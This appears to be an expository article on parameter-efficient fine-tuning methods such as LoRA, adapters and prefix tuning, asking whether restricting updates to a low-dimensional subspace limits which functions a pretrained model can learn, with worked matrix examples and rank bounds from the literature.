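# Whether fine-tuning in a low-dimensional parameter subspace limits what a pretrained model can learn

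## How fine-tuning is restricted, and what a cap could mean

A neural network is a long calculation controlled by many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, most of the weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer of the model receives a list of numbers representing a piece of text, multiplies it by the layer's matrices, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) picture training as a walk over hills and valleys, where each setting of the weights is a point on the map, the loss is the height of the ground there, and the training algorithm searches for a way down.

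Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, a long first round of training in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The leading models now have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a far smaller set of examples, chosen for a purpose such as summarising conversations or turning questions into database queries. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change.

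Much fine-tuning is parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), in which developers freeze all or nearly all of the pretrained weights and train only a small set of numbers, called the adapter, which is often less than one percent of the size of the model. Whether a model restricted in this way learns less depends on what kind of freedom to change the method takes away, and on what "learn less" means.

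### Why people train fewer weights

The first reason to restrict fine-tuning was storage, since full fine-tuning produces a complete new model for every task. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby et al. (2019) compared full fine-tuning with adapters on nine language tests, using Google's text model BERT. Full fine-tuning required nine times the original number of weights in total, while adapters required 1.3 times and scored an average of 80.0 instead of 80.4. The savings grow with the size of the model. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. For a hundred tasks, fully fine-tuned copies would fill about 35 terabytes, whereas one copy and a hundred 35-megabyte adapters would take up 354 gigabytes. Small adapters also let a single server hold many versions of a model in memory and answer requests to all of them together.

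Freezing weights also greatly reduces the memory needed for training. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps running statistics for each weight it trains, often at higher precision than the weight itself, but keeps none for frozen weights. For GPT-3, freezing weights cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The saving in arithmetic is less certain than the saving in memory. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, Thinking Machines counts N² multiplications to run the layer forward, N² to carry the error signal back through it, and N² to work out how each weight should change. Freezing the matrix replaces the last N² with a much smaller number, which leaves slightly more than two thirds of the total. But *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most common kind of adapter adds operations, in training as well as in use, and that training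 is faster mainly because less data moves between machines.

Beyond these practical reasons, restricting fine-tuning is intuitively appealing because fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with pretraining datasets. Thinking Machines remarks that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what can be learned from a megabit or a gigabit of examples.

### The general form

Write all D weights of a model as one long list, θ. Full fine-tuning may move θ anywhere. A restricted method keeps the pretrained values θ₀ fixed and trains a short list z of d numbers, with d much smaller than D:

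θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed table with D rows and d columns that converts a change in z into a change in the weights. Training starts with z at zero, so the model starts with its pretrained weights. At each step, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the d numbers in z and adjusts only those numbers. If D were 3 and d were 2, the weights could move only on a tilted plane through their starting point. With billions of weights and a few thousand trained numbers, training is likewise confined to a thin, flat slice of the space of weights and cannot reach any setting outside it.

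The choice of P determines the method. If P has a single 1 in each column, in a different row each time, the method trains d of the weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If P has as many columns as there are weights and copies z across, the result is full fine-tuning. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues filled P with random numbers to find out how few trained numbers a task needs (its intrinsic dimension). They trained networks from scratch, and others later applied the idea to pretrained models. With a random P, training only d numbers changes every weight in the model, but the changes are limited to combinations of d random directions, so the weights can't change independently.

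### LoRA

The method that most people now use came from Microsoft. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves each chosen weight matrix W frozen and replaces it in the calculation by

W + (a/r)BA

If W maps a list of d_in numbers to a list of d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model is unchanged. The constant a scales the update, and dividing by r keeps the update's strength roughly steady when a developer tries a different r.

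The number r, called the rank, is the largest number of independent directions that the change to W can have. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the full width of the output. Two inputs that A reduces to the same r numbers therefore receive the same correction, however much they differ otherwise. Only the change to W is restricted. W keeps the rank it had from pretraining, and the sum of W and the change is usually no simpler than W was.

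LoRA at rank r trains r(d_in + d_out) numbers per matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size in a mid-sized language model, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 update to it trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 weights, and a rank-1 update trains 8,192. At rank 2,048, half the matrix's width, LoRA trains as many numbers as the matrix has weights, so it saves parameters only below that rank. After training, a developer can permanently add (a/r)BA to W, and the merged model has the same shape and speed as the original.

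Earlier work had suggested that large networks can learn a task while moving in few dimensions. Hu and colleagues based their design on the conjecture that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix likewise has a low "intrinsic rank". Their main evidence came from GPT-3, where they adapted two of the matrices in each attention layer (the part of the model that lets one token draw on others) and varied the rank. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4 percent at rank 1 and 73.5 percent at rank 64. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 91.3 and 91.4 percent. When they adapted only the query matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was around 70 percent, and going from rank 4 to rank 64 did not raise it, so the choice of matrices mattered as well as the rank. They also compared the trained matrices at rank 8 and rank 64 and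 found that the strongest direction was largely shared, while the others mostly were not.

This is good evidence that a very small update was enough for those two tests. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture as stated, because the analysis covered only the updates that LoRA learned, which could not have had high rank, and not the changes that unrestricted full fine-tuning makes.

LoRA trains in a "subspace" only in a loose sense. The weight change is a product of two trained matrices, so doubling both A and B quadruples it, and the sum of two rank-8 changes can have rank 16, which exceeds the rank-8 limit. The reachable settings therefore form a curved surface through θ₀ and not a flat slice. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers both cases by replacing P with a general map from few numbers to many. *Uni-LoRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines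 the two forms by applying the flat formula to LoRA itself. It puts all the entries of every A and B into one list and generates that list from a much shorter trained vector. On Gemma-7B, an open Google model, it reports results comparable to LoRA's with 0.52 million trained numbers, about a quarter of one percent of the number LoRA used.

Dozens of other LoRA variants exist. He et al. ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 of them and found that plain LoRA matched or beat most of them when its settings were well chosen, especially the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Plain LoRA is therefore a fair stand-in for the variants when asking whether fine-tuning has a cap.

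### The other families

Bias-only tuning freezes a layer's matrices and trains only the constants that the layer adds after multiplying by them. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained 0.08 percent of the larger BERT model's parameters this way, and on small and medium-sized training sets the model performed about as well as it did with full fine-tuning.

Normalization-only tuning trains the factors that rescale the numbers passing between a model's layers. Houlsby and colleagues had found this too weak on its own for BERT, but Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, used it to adapt text models to handle images. In the most restricted version, they trained about 0.004 percent of the parameters.

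Houlsby and colleagues designed adapter layers, which are small new layers inserted between a pretrained model's existing ones. Each adapter reduces a list of d numbers to m, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original list. Each has 2md + d + m parameters. Adapters can't be merged into the frozen weights because of the nonlinear function, and Hu and colleagues found that they slowed a mid-sized GPT-2 model by 20 to 30 percent when it processed one short text at a time.

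Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains extra vectors that it places before the input, where they act like words outside the model's vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that this matches full fine-tuning once models exceed some billions of parameters. Prefix tuning, from Li and Liang (2021) in *Prefix-Tuning*, adds trained vectors at every layer, not only at the input. In their main experiments, it trained 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model has.

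Bias-only and normalization-only tuning are exact cases of θ₀ + Pz, where P selects certain weights. Inserted layers and prefixes add new parts to the model, so they fit the subject only in the wider sense that training a few parameters changes how a large frozen network behaves. Current practice is less varied than this list. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who fine-tune text-generating models mostly choose LoRA or a method built on it. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as standard, inserted layers as rarely used and bias-only tuning as historical.

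### Four questions in one

Whether the restriction caps what the model can learn is at least four separate questions, and a method can pass on one of them and fail on another.

A cap could mean a limit on which input-output behaviours the model can have under any setting of its trainable numbers, whether or not training would find that setting. The restriction rules out most settings of the weights, but it may not rule out most behaviours, because many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Hu and colleagues argued that using LoRA on all matrices and training the biases roughly recovers the range of full fine-tuning once the LoRA rank r is as high as the rank of the pretrained matrices. Their argument does not establish what happens at rank 8.

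Storage is the number of bits of information about its training data that the adapter can hold. In the rank-8 example, the adapter's 65,536 numbers, at 16 bits each, occupy about a million bits, and it cannot hold more than that. How many bits per parameter trained adapters hold in practice has to be measured. Storage can limit what the model learns even when reach seems ample. For example, for each of a million telephone numbers, there may be an adapter setting that makes the model recite it, even if no single setting makes the model recite them all.

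Training may fail to find a suitable parameter setting even when one exists. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) constructs such settings mathematically, but warns that its results may not carry over to training by gradient descent, the usual method. When Li and Liang trained prefix vectors directly, training was unstable and the results were slightly worse. It worked better to have an auxiliary network generate the vectors during training and then discard the network. Direct training could in principle reach every prefix the auxiliary network can produce, so the network changed only how training searched for one. Thinking Machines makes a similar distinction for LoRA. Having enough capacity to store what a dataset teaches does not guarantee anything about how many examples or how much computation the learning will take.

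Most users care whether scores fall on real tasks, but scores depend on more than which models a method can reach. In the GPT-3 experiments of Hu and colleagues, full fine-tuning scored 89.5 percent on MultiNLI, while a LoRA with 4.7 million trained parameters scored 91.7. Since a LoRA update can be merged into the weights, full fine-tuning could have reached the same model, but it ended up at a worse one. A tie on a benchmark doesn't show that the restriction is harmless either, because the benchmark may require very little learning. Ben-Zaken and colleagues took their results as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly elicits what the model already learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it something it lacks. On a reading-comprehension test, their bias-only method beat full fine-tuning when there were few training examples but did worse when there were many. Hu and colleagues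 did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on, for example, a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining.

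## Whether restricted updates reach fewer functions than full fine-tuning

Merging a LoRA update into W produces an ordinary weight matrix that full fine-tuning could also reach. But if full fine-tuning changes W by a matrix of rank 20, no rank-8 LoRA update can equal that change. The weights LoRA can reach are therefore a strict subset of those full fine-tuning can reach, so LoRA's best attainable training loss cannot be lower than that of full fine-tuning.

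Low-rank updates can reach fewer weight settings than full fine-tuning, but they don't necessarily reach fewer functions, because different weight settings can compute the same function. The claim that LoRA limits what a model can learn therefore needs a separate argument, but papers on LoRA often infer it directly from the restriction on weights. *Enhancing Low-Rank Adaptation with Structured Nonlinear Transformations* (2025), for instance, asserts that the low-rank design "inevitably limits the expressiveness of the learned adaptations".

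### The geometry of the reachable weights

For an m by n matrix, the changes of rank at most r form a set of dimension r(m + n − r), meaning that this many numbers can vary independently at a typical point of the set. LoRA writes the change as a product BA, where B is m by r and A is r by n, and trains all r(m + n) entries. The r² surplus is redundant, because replacing B with BQ⁻¹ and A with QA, for any invertible r by r matrix Q, leaves BA and therefore the model unchanged. Ding, Zazo and Hensman (2026), in *Rotated Manifold Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation*, design a training algorithm around this redundancy, so that it works on the product rather than on A and B separately. For a rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the 65,536 trained numbers give 65,472 dimensions, whereas the space of all changes to the matrix has almost 16.8 million.

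The set is also curved, as the smallest case shows. A 2 by 2 matrix with rows (w₁, w₂) and (w₃, w₄) has rank at most 1 exactly when w₁w₄ = w₂w₃. This equation defines a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of 2 by 2 matrices, which agrees with the formula. The surface is not a linear subspace, because a linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its members. The diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both satisfy the equation, but their sum is the identity matrix, for which w₁w₄ is 1 and w₂w₃ is 0.

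Random subspace training and bias-only tuning do stay within a linear subspace. LoRA does too if A stays frozen at its random starting values and only B changes, because B₁A + B₂A = (B₁ + B₂)A, which has the same form. The subspace then has dimension mr, or 32,768 in the example above. However, the layer keeps its pretrained output for any input that A maps to zero, however long training lasts.

A flat subspace fixed before training permanently rules out most directions, but ordinary LoRA does not. Even rank-1 LoRA can change any single weight in W, because a change to one weight alone is a rank-1 matrix, but it can't change all the weights independently. The directions available to LoRA also shift during training. B usually starts at zero, so a small change in A has no effect at first, and the first step can only move W by a change in B multiplied by A. Once B has grown, changes in A also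 affect W. Takeda and Yamaguchi (2026), in *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation*, modify LoRA's training so that each step follows the currently available direction closest to that of full fine-tuning.

Si, Yang and Shen (2024), in *See Further for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, describe all PEFT as "subspace tuning", but by subspaces they mean the sets of input and output directions of a single matrix W, not subspaces of the model's parameters. Some methods rescale or turn those directions, LoRA adds new ones, and a few methods do both. On their account, PEFT aims to bring the adapted matrix as close as possible to an optimal matrix W*, typically the one that full fine-tuning would find. This is a reasonable description of how the methods are built but a poor guide to which functions they can reach. If many weight settings compute the same function, an adapted matrix can be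 far from W* and behave identically. *Delta Tuning* (2022), a survey of PEFT, bounds how much worse a low-dimensional method's loss can be than full fine-tuning's. The bound grows with the distance between full fine-tuning's weights and the nearest weights the method can reach, so a small distance guarantees a similar loss, but a large distance doesn't guarantee a worse one.

Si and colleagues also compared three forms of LoRA that can reach the same functions but scored differently. Plain LoRA trains two matrices, and the other two forms place either a diagonal matrix or an arbitrary r by r matrix between them. On a standard set of language tests, with three text models and ranks from 2 to 16, the arbitrary matrix generally did best and plain LoRA worst. Si and colleagues attribute this partly to greater expressive power, but their own algebra shows that each form converts into the others,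 so all three produce exactly the same set of weight changes. The differences in score must therefore come from training. They may also shrink with better settings, since He, Ye and colleagues found that plain LoRA matched most of its variants once they had tuned the learning rate.

### From weights to functions

A model that consists of one 2×2 matrix, W = I, returns its two input numbers unchanged. Changing W to 3I, which triples both numbers, requires adding 2I. Since 2I has rank 2, no rank-1 update can make this change.

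If the model instead has two layers, W₁ = W₂ = I, with no nonlinearity between them, it computes the same function as before. Adding diag(2, 0) to the first matrix and diag(0, 2) to the second, both rank-1 changes, gives diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3). The input (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) after the first layer and (3, 3) after the second. The product of the two matrices is 3I, so the model triples every input. Full fine-tuning can reach other weights that do this, such as W₁ = 3I with W₂ = I. Rank-1 updates reach very few of them, but reaching one is enough to compute the function. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) prove a general version, in which the ranks of updates to successive linear layers add up.

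An even tighter restriction works almost as well here. If we train only the first column of W₁ and the second column of W₂ and freeze the rest at their starting values, four of the eight weights can change, so training stays in a flat subspace of half the full dimension. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the model can still compute every linear function of two numbers whose matrix has a non-zero bottom-right entry. It cannot compute the swap, which turns (x, y) into (y, x). It can get arbitrarily close, but only with larger and larger weights. The restricted model therefore reaches fewer functions than full fine-tuning, but it loses only a small set of them, all with a zero in the bottom-right entry. Ordinary rank-1 LoRA can compute the swap exactly, because the swap differs from I by a rank-1 matrix.

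The one-layer example also shows that low rank and few parameters are different restrictions. Training only the two diagonal entries of W can produce 3I, while a rank-1 update cannot, even though it has four trainable numbers. Some PEFT methods also make high-rank changes with few parameters. SAM-PARSER, an image-segmentation method that Si and colleagues discuss, trains only the 512 singular values of two 256 by 256 matrices (singular values are the strengths of a matrix's independent directions). Its changes can have full rank, but they can only strengthen or weaken directions those matrices already have.

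Real networks are not linear, but they also have redundancy. Many use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) provides a way to measure this redundancy. The functional dimension at a given setting of the weights is the number of independent ways in which the function changes when the weights change very slightly. Subtracting this number from the total number of weights gives the redundancy at that setting. Redundancy varies from one setting to another, so one cannot work out a pretrained model's redundancy from its architecture alone.

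Even in a single layer, a task can require an update of lower rank than the ideal change. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives an exact formula for the error that remains after the best rank-r update. Let K be the desired change to the layer's matrix, let C describe how the layer's inputs are spread out, let S describe how much an error in each output direction matters, and let T = S^(1/2) K C^(1/2). The expected squared error is then the sum of the squares of all but the r largest singular values of T. It is zero exactly when T has rank at most r, which can happen even if K has a much higher rank.

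In the tripling example, K is 2I. If the inputs are spread evenly in both directions and both outputs matter equally, T is also 2I, whose singular values are both 2. The best rank-1 update then cuts the expected squared error from 8 to 4. But if the two numbers in every input are equal, a rank-1 update can match 3I exactly on those inputs. The matrix whose four entries are all 1 has rank 1, and it adds (2t, 2t) to the input (t, t), giving (3t, 3t).

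The computation after the layer can also reduce the rank an update needs. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) defines LoRA's reachable functions, in a simple case, as g((W₀ + BA)x), where g is a fixed function that stands for everything after the adapted matrix. Two sets of weights that differ only in ways g discards give the same function. For example, if g only adds the matrix's two outputs together, changing one row of weights is enough to triple their sum, so rank 1 is again sufficient.

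### Counting dimensions

A small adapter still cannot reach every function. A smooth family with d parameters cannot fill a family of functions with more than d dimensions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. (Smoothness matters because some infinitely jagged curves do fill a square.) In the two-layer example, the linear functions from two inputs to two outputs form a four-dimensional family. Two rank-1 updates have three dimensions each, which is more than enough. Four well-chosen weights are just enough to cover nearly all of the family, but three trained numbers cannot do this, however they are chosen.

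The same count applies to a large model. An adapter with one percent as many numbers as the model has weights could match the full range of functions only if at least 99 percent of the model's dimensions were redundant. Nobody has shown that much redundancy in a pretrained language model, and it would be surprising to find. So the common claim that restricted updates reach fewer functions is very probably true if two functions count as the same only when they agree exactly on every possible input. This doesn't show that anyone would want any of the unreachable functions, or that the adapter can't approximate them closely.

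A version of the argument applies to a finite training set. Suppose the model produces k numbers for each of n examples, giving nk outputs in total. Let the Jacobian J be the nk × D matrix that records how fast each output changes with each weight. A small change Δθ to the weights then changes the outputs by about JΔθ. Under the restriction θ = θ₀ + Pz, the outputs change by about JPz. Since z has only d entries, these changes span at most d dimensions. Small updates can therefore produce every small target change in the outputs only if JP has rank nk, which requires d to be at least nk.

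For 10,000 examples with 10 scores each, nk is 100,000. A rank-8 update to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 65,472 dimensions, so it could not fit arbitrary scores on all the examples, although updates to several such matrices might. Taking larger steps does not remove this limit, because with fewer than nk trained numbers, the outputs the model can reach form a smooth surface that misses almost every possible target. Having d ≥ nk is not sufficient either. Adding more directions may not help if they barely affect the outputs, and even full fine-tuning can fit every target only if J has rank nk.

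Fitting a real dataset requires much less than being able to fit any target. In *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, Zheng and Proutiere (2026) derive how far a LoRA model's predictions end up from those of a fully fine-tuned model, assuming a squared-error loss and changes small enough for the linear approximation to hold. LoRA's Jacobian is then J multiplied by a fixed matrix built from the starting values of A and B, which serves as P. Let Z be the list of errors that the pretrained model makes on the dataset. Full fine-tuning corrects the part of Z that lies in the range of J, meaning the output changes that J can produce, while LoRA corrects the part that lies in the range of JP. The gap in predictions is the size of the difference between these two parts. Z contains only the errors that the pretrained model actually makes, so the gap doesn't depend on whether LoRA could correct others.

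The gap can therefore vanish even when d is far below nk. In the extreme case, P has a single column that points from the pretrained weights to full fine-tuning's solution, and training one number works as well as training all the weights. A developer would have to know that direction in advance. Small subspaces are plausible even without that knowledge, because a pretrained model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. If its answers are right but in the wrong format, one correction can fix thousands of examples, whereas random labels require a separate correction for each example. Many tasks are also less strict than the equation suggests, because they require only that the right answer get the highest score, which many different outputs satisfy.

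The choice of subspace matters as well as its size. Zheng and Proutiere used their formula to choose better starting values for A and B, and report faster training and higher scores than existing LoRA variants on standard language tests. They kept the rank the same, so the gains did not come from expanding the set of functions LoRA can reach.

### Methods that add computation

Full fine-tuning could also produce every restricted model discussed so far, but this is not true of methods that add new parts to the network. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) describe three families of methods as a change Δh to the vector h that some part of the model outputs. In LoRA, Δh is a linear function of the input, while in an inserted adapter layer it is nonlinear. Prefix tuning has a form similar to the adapter layer's, with the prefix length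 acting as the rank, because its Δh is always a mixture of the same few vectors.

Inserting an adapter layer with a nonlinear function can let a model compute functions that full fine-tuning of the original model can't reach. Consider the model y = wx, which has a single weight. Full fine-tuning can only change w, so the result is always a straight line through zero. Suppose instead that w is frozen at 1 and an inserted adapter layer computes y + 2·ReLU(−y). For x = 3 the model returns 3, and for x = −3 it returns −3 + 6 = 3, so it computes the absolute value of x, which no value of w can do. A real language model already contains many nonlinear functions and may be able to imitate a small inserted layer, but this is not guaranteed. Conversely, a narrow inserted layer won't reproduce everything that retraining all the weights can do. In general, neither set of functions contains the other,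 so the method is a subset of full fine-tuning only if the comparison is with full fine-tuning of the enlarged model.

*Delta Tuning* argues that the universal approximation theorem guarantees the quality of inserted layers. Under this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. The width condition matters because developers deliberately keep inserted layers narrow. An inserted layer also receives only the output of the frozen layers before it, so it can't recover information they have lost.

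*AFA-LoRA* (2025) puts a nonlinear function between LoRA's two matrices and gradually makes it linear during training, so a developer can merge the finished adapter into W as usual. The method is meant to make LoRA more expressive, but plain LoRA can also represent the finished model, so any improvement must come from how the model was trained.

Prompts and prefixes also add extra positions for the model to attend to. When an attention layer receives a single token, that token gets all the attention, and the output is a fixed matrix times the token's vector. Retraining the layer changes the matrix but leaves the function linear. Adding one prefix vector makes the function nonlinear, because the layer then divides its attention between the prefix and the token in proportions that depend on the token.

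In another respect prefixes are weak. The formula of He, Ma and colleagues for an attention head with a prefix is

h ← (1 − λ)h + λΔh

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The original output h shrinks as a whole. If the head attended to two words of the text in the ratio three to one, it still does so afterwards. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, take this as the central limitation. They conclude that full fine-tuning can express strictly more than prompts or prefixes can, even when it trains no more parameters than they do, because prompts and prefixes cannot change the relative attention over the content and can only bias a layer's output. The bias is not a constant, though. As the formula in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) makes clear, it depends on the token that is doing the attending. And the single-token case shows that their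 ranking holds only if the fully fine-tuned model has spare positions as well.

The limit that Petrov and colleagues describe is compatible with *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), which proves that prompts alone can steer one frozen transformer (the network design behind today's language models) to approximate any sequence function that doesn't change too steeply, to any accuracy. The theorem establishes that some transformer with this property exists, and the proof builds one for the purpose, which works rather like an interpreter with the prompt as its program. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) objects that results of this type depend on particular weights, which training may never find or even come near. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, adds that they don't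 imply that anyone could learn the right prefix in practice. For an ordinary pretrained model, Petrov and colleagues' limit is the more informative result.

### Merging and restarting

LoRA's rank limit applies to a single adapter, but a developer can train several in sequence. ReLoRA, which Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) introduced for pretraining, repeatedly trains a rank-r update, merges it into W, and starts a new update from zero. After N rounds, the total change can have rank Nr. The rank can grow in the same way when a model learns a series of tasks and the update is merged after each one, as in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026). *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning* generalizes this strategy by alternating between choosing a new subspace, using the full gradient, and training inside it. It proves convergence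 in the space of all the weights. Such methods still save memory during training, but they save less storage, because the sum of N updates takes as much room as one adapter of rank Nr.

Restarts let the total change exceed rank r, but they don't guarantee a better model. Lialin and colleagues found that restarts alone did not improve a model with 130 million weights. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 34.25 with restarts and 34.17 without. They attribute this to Adam's running statistics, which carry over from the old update and push the new one in the same direction. Clearing most of those statistics and briefly lowering the learning rate at each restart reduced perplexity to 29.77. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights and began with ordinary full training, ReLoRA reached 17.27, compared with 18.23 for LoRA without restarts and 16.83 for full training.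 In a 350-million-weight model, the singular values of ReLoRA's total change also resembled those of full training much more than LoRA's did.

In *Investigating ReLoRA*, Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) tried the method on models with 11 and 66 million weights, without the initial full training. The smaller model's loss was almost as low as with full training, but the larger model's was clearly higher. They ran each configuration only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is how evenly a matrix uses its available directions. ReLoRA reduced it, although each restart could have increased it.

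## How much rank the theorems require

The rank LoRA needs depends on the model it has to imitate. If the target can be any transformer of the same size, the known proof uses a rank of half the embedding size, or 2,048 in a mid-sized language model. Developers get good results at rank 8, which is consistent with the proof because the higher rank is enough for any target, and a particular target may need far less. Showing that a rank is too low requires a lower bound, a proof that every update of that rank leaves some error. The known lower bounds cover only simple models or single parts of a large one. Even where a suitable update exists, training may not find it.

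### Linear networks

In the two-layer tripling example, two rank-1 updates did the work of one rank-2 update. Zeng and Lee calculate exactly how far this goes. Their frozen model has L linear layers, each a D by D matrix, so it multiplies its input by the product of all L matrices. The target multiplies its input by a single matrix V. Let E be V minus the frozen product. If every layer gets an update of rank at most r, the smallest error that any choice of updates can achieve is

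σ_(rL+1)(E)

which is the largest singular value of E that remains after removing the top rL. The error here is the greatest distance between the two models' outputs over all inputs of length 1. In the tripling example, E is 2I, which has two singular values, both equal to 2. A single layer with a rank-1 update removes one of them and leaves an error of 2. Two layers remove both.

The proof is easiest to follow with two layers, W₁ and W₂, and updates Δ₁ and Δ₂. Multiplying out gives the total change to the product:

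(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

Multiplying a matrix by another cannot raise its rank, so each term on the right has rank at most r, and the total change has rank at most 2r. With L layers there are L such terms, so the limit is rL. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem shows that the smallest error with which a matrix of rank rL can approximate E is σ_(rL+1)(E), so no set of updates can achieve a smaller error.

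To reach this error, Zeng and Lee split the best rank-rL approximation of E into L pieces of rank r, then solve for the update to one layer at a time. With two layers and pieces E₁ and E₂, the updates are Δ₁ = W₂⁻¹E₁ and Δ₂ = E₂(W₁ + Δ₁)⁻¹. The frozen matrices must therefore be invertible, and the split must keep W₁ + Δ₁ invertible too. Zeng and Lee show that such a split exists under a condition that matrices with random entries meet with probability 1.

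For linear networks, matching the target exactly therefore requires a rank of at least rank(E)/L in every layer, and that rank is sufficient. With 32 layers of width 4,096, a full-rank E needs rank 128 per layer. The adapters then contain 32 × 128 × 8,192 parameters, about 33.6 million, which is twice as many as the target matrix has. Spreading the update over more layers lowers the rank needed in each but doesn't reduce the total number of trained parameters, which falls only when E has lower rank. If E has rank 256, for example, rank 8 in each of the 32 layers is enough, with about 2.1 million trained parameters.

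### ReLU networks and transformers

Zeng and Lee extend the result to ReLU networks by making every layer but the last act as a linear one. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a layer is linear if its biases are large enough to keep every number entering its ReLUs positive. Such biases exist as long as the inputs are bounded. Zeng and Lee use the last layer's bias to cancel the constants that these biases add, and choose the low-rank updates as in the linear case. The adapted network can then match any one-layer ReLU network. The construction requires training the biases as well as the low-rank matrices.

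For deeper targets, they group the frozen layers. A four-layer network can imitate a two-layer one by using its first two layers for the target's first layer and its last two for the second. In general, a suitable update exists if

r ≥ D × (target depth) / (frozen depth)

when the frozen depth is a multiple of the target depth. A 32-layer network of width 4,096 can imitate any four-layer network of that width at rank 512. To imitate any 32-layer network, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, the formula gives rank 4,096, the full width of the matrices. LoRA then trains twice as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

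Such high ranks are less surprising given that the theorem applies even to a frozen network with random weights. A random network contains nothing useful for the task, so the adapters have to specify the entire target. Zeng and Lee point out that the adapters need only about twice as many parameters as the target has. In a random network, LoRA across all the layers can reproduce a given one-layer target with about 2D² parameters, whereas training every layer except the first fails to do so with probability 1, even though it adjusts (L − 1)D² weights.

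A pretrained network should need less rank, because the sufficient rank depends on how much each target layer differs from the frozen layers assigned to it. In the four-layer example, suppose the first frozen layer already equals the target's first layer. That layer needs no update, and the other three can together match the target's second layer, so each needs a lower-rank update than if only two were used.

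Unlike the linear result, the ReLU result gives no lower bound on the required rank. Zeng and Lee's experiments suggest that the required rank can be lower than the formula gives. They adapted four-layer networks of width 16 to imitate two-layer targets, for which the formula gives rank 8. The error was close to zero from rank 8 upwards, as predicted, but at low ranks ordinary gradient training produced better updates than the construction in the proof. Zeng and Lee suspect that the construction uses more rank than necessary because it forces the network to match the target's intermediate outputs as well as its final ones.

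For transformers, updates with a rank of half the embedding size D (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) are provably enough to imitate any transformer of the same size. The factor of one half again comes from adding ranks. The attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so two updates of rank D/2 can together make a change of rank D. The value and output matrices form a similar pair. Almost all the updates are to attention matrices, and the rest are to the biases, one matrix in the last block and the output layer. The proof leaves out skip connections, which standard transformers use throughout to add a layer's input to its output.

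At a rank of half the matrix's width, LoRA no longer saves any parameters. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, and it doesn't explain why rank 8 works. In its general form, the required rank is half the largest gap between the frozen model and the target. Zeng and Lee measure the gap in each block as the rank of the change that block needs. If no gap exceeds 16, rank 8 is enough. The theorem doesn't establish whether real tasks have gaps this small, which has to be tested empirically.

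### When a low rank must fail

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) contains a true lower bound, for a single adapted matrix. It assumes that the new task uses only directions that the original task did not use, so the pretrained matrix contributes nothing to it. The update then has to supply the whole of the matrix Θ that solves the new task, and its loss is at least

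s² × (σ_(r+1)² + σ_(r+2)² + …)

where the σ are the singular values of Θ and s is a constant that depends on the task. Every singular value beyond the first r adds to the loss, and no training algorithm can avoid this.

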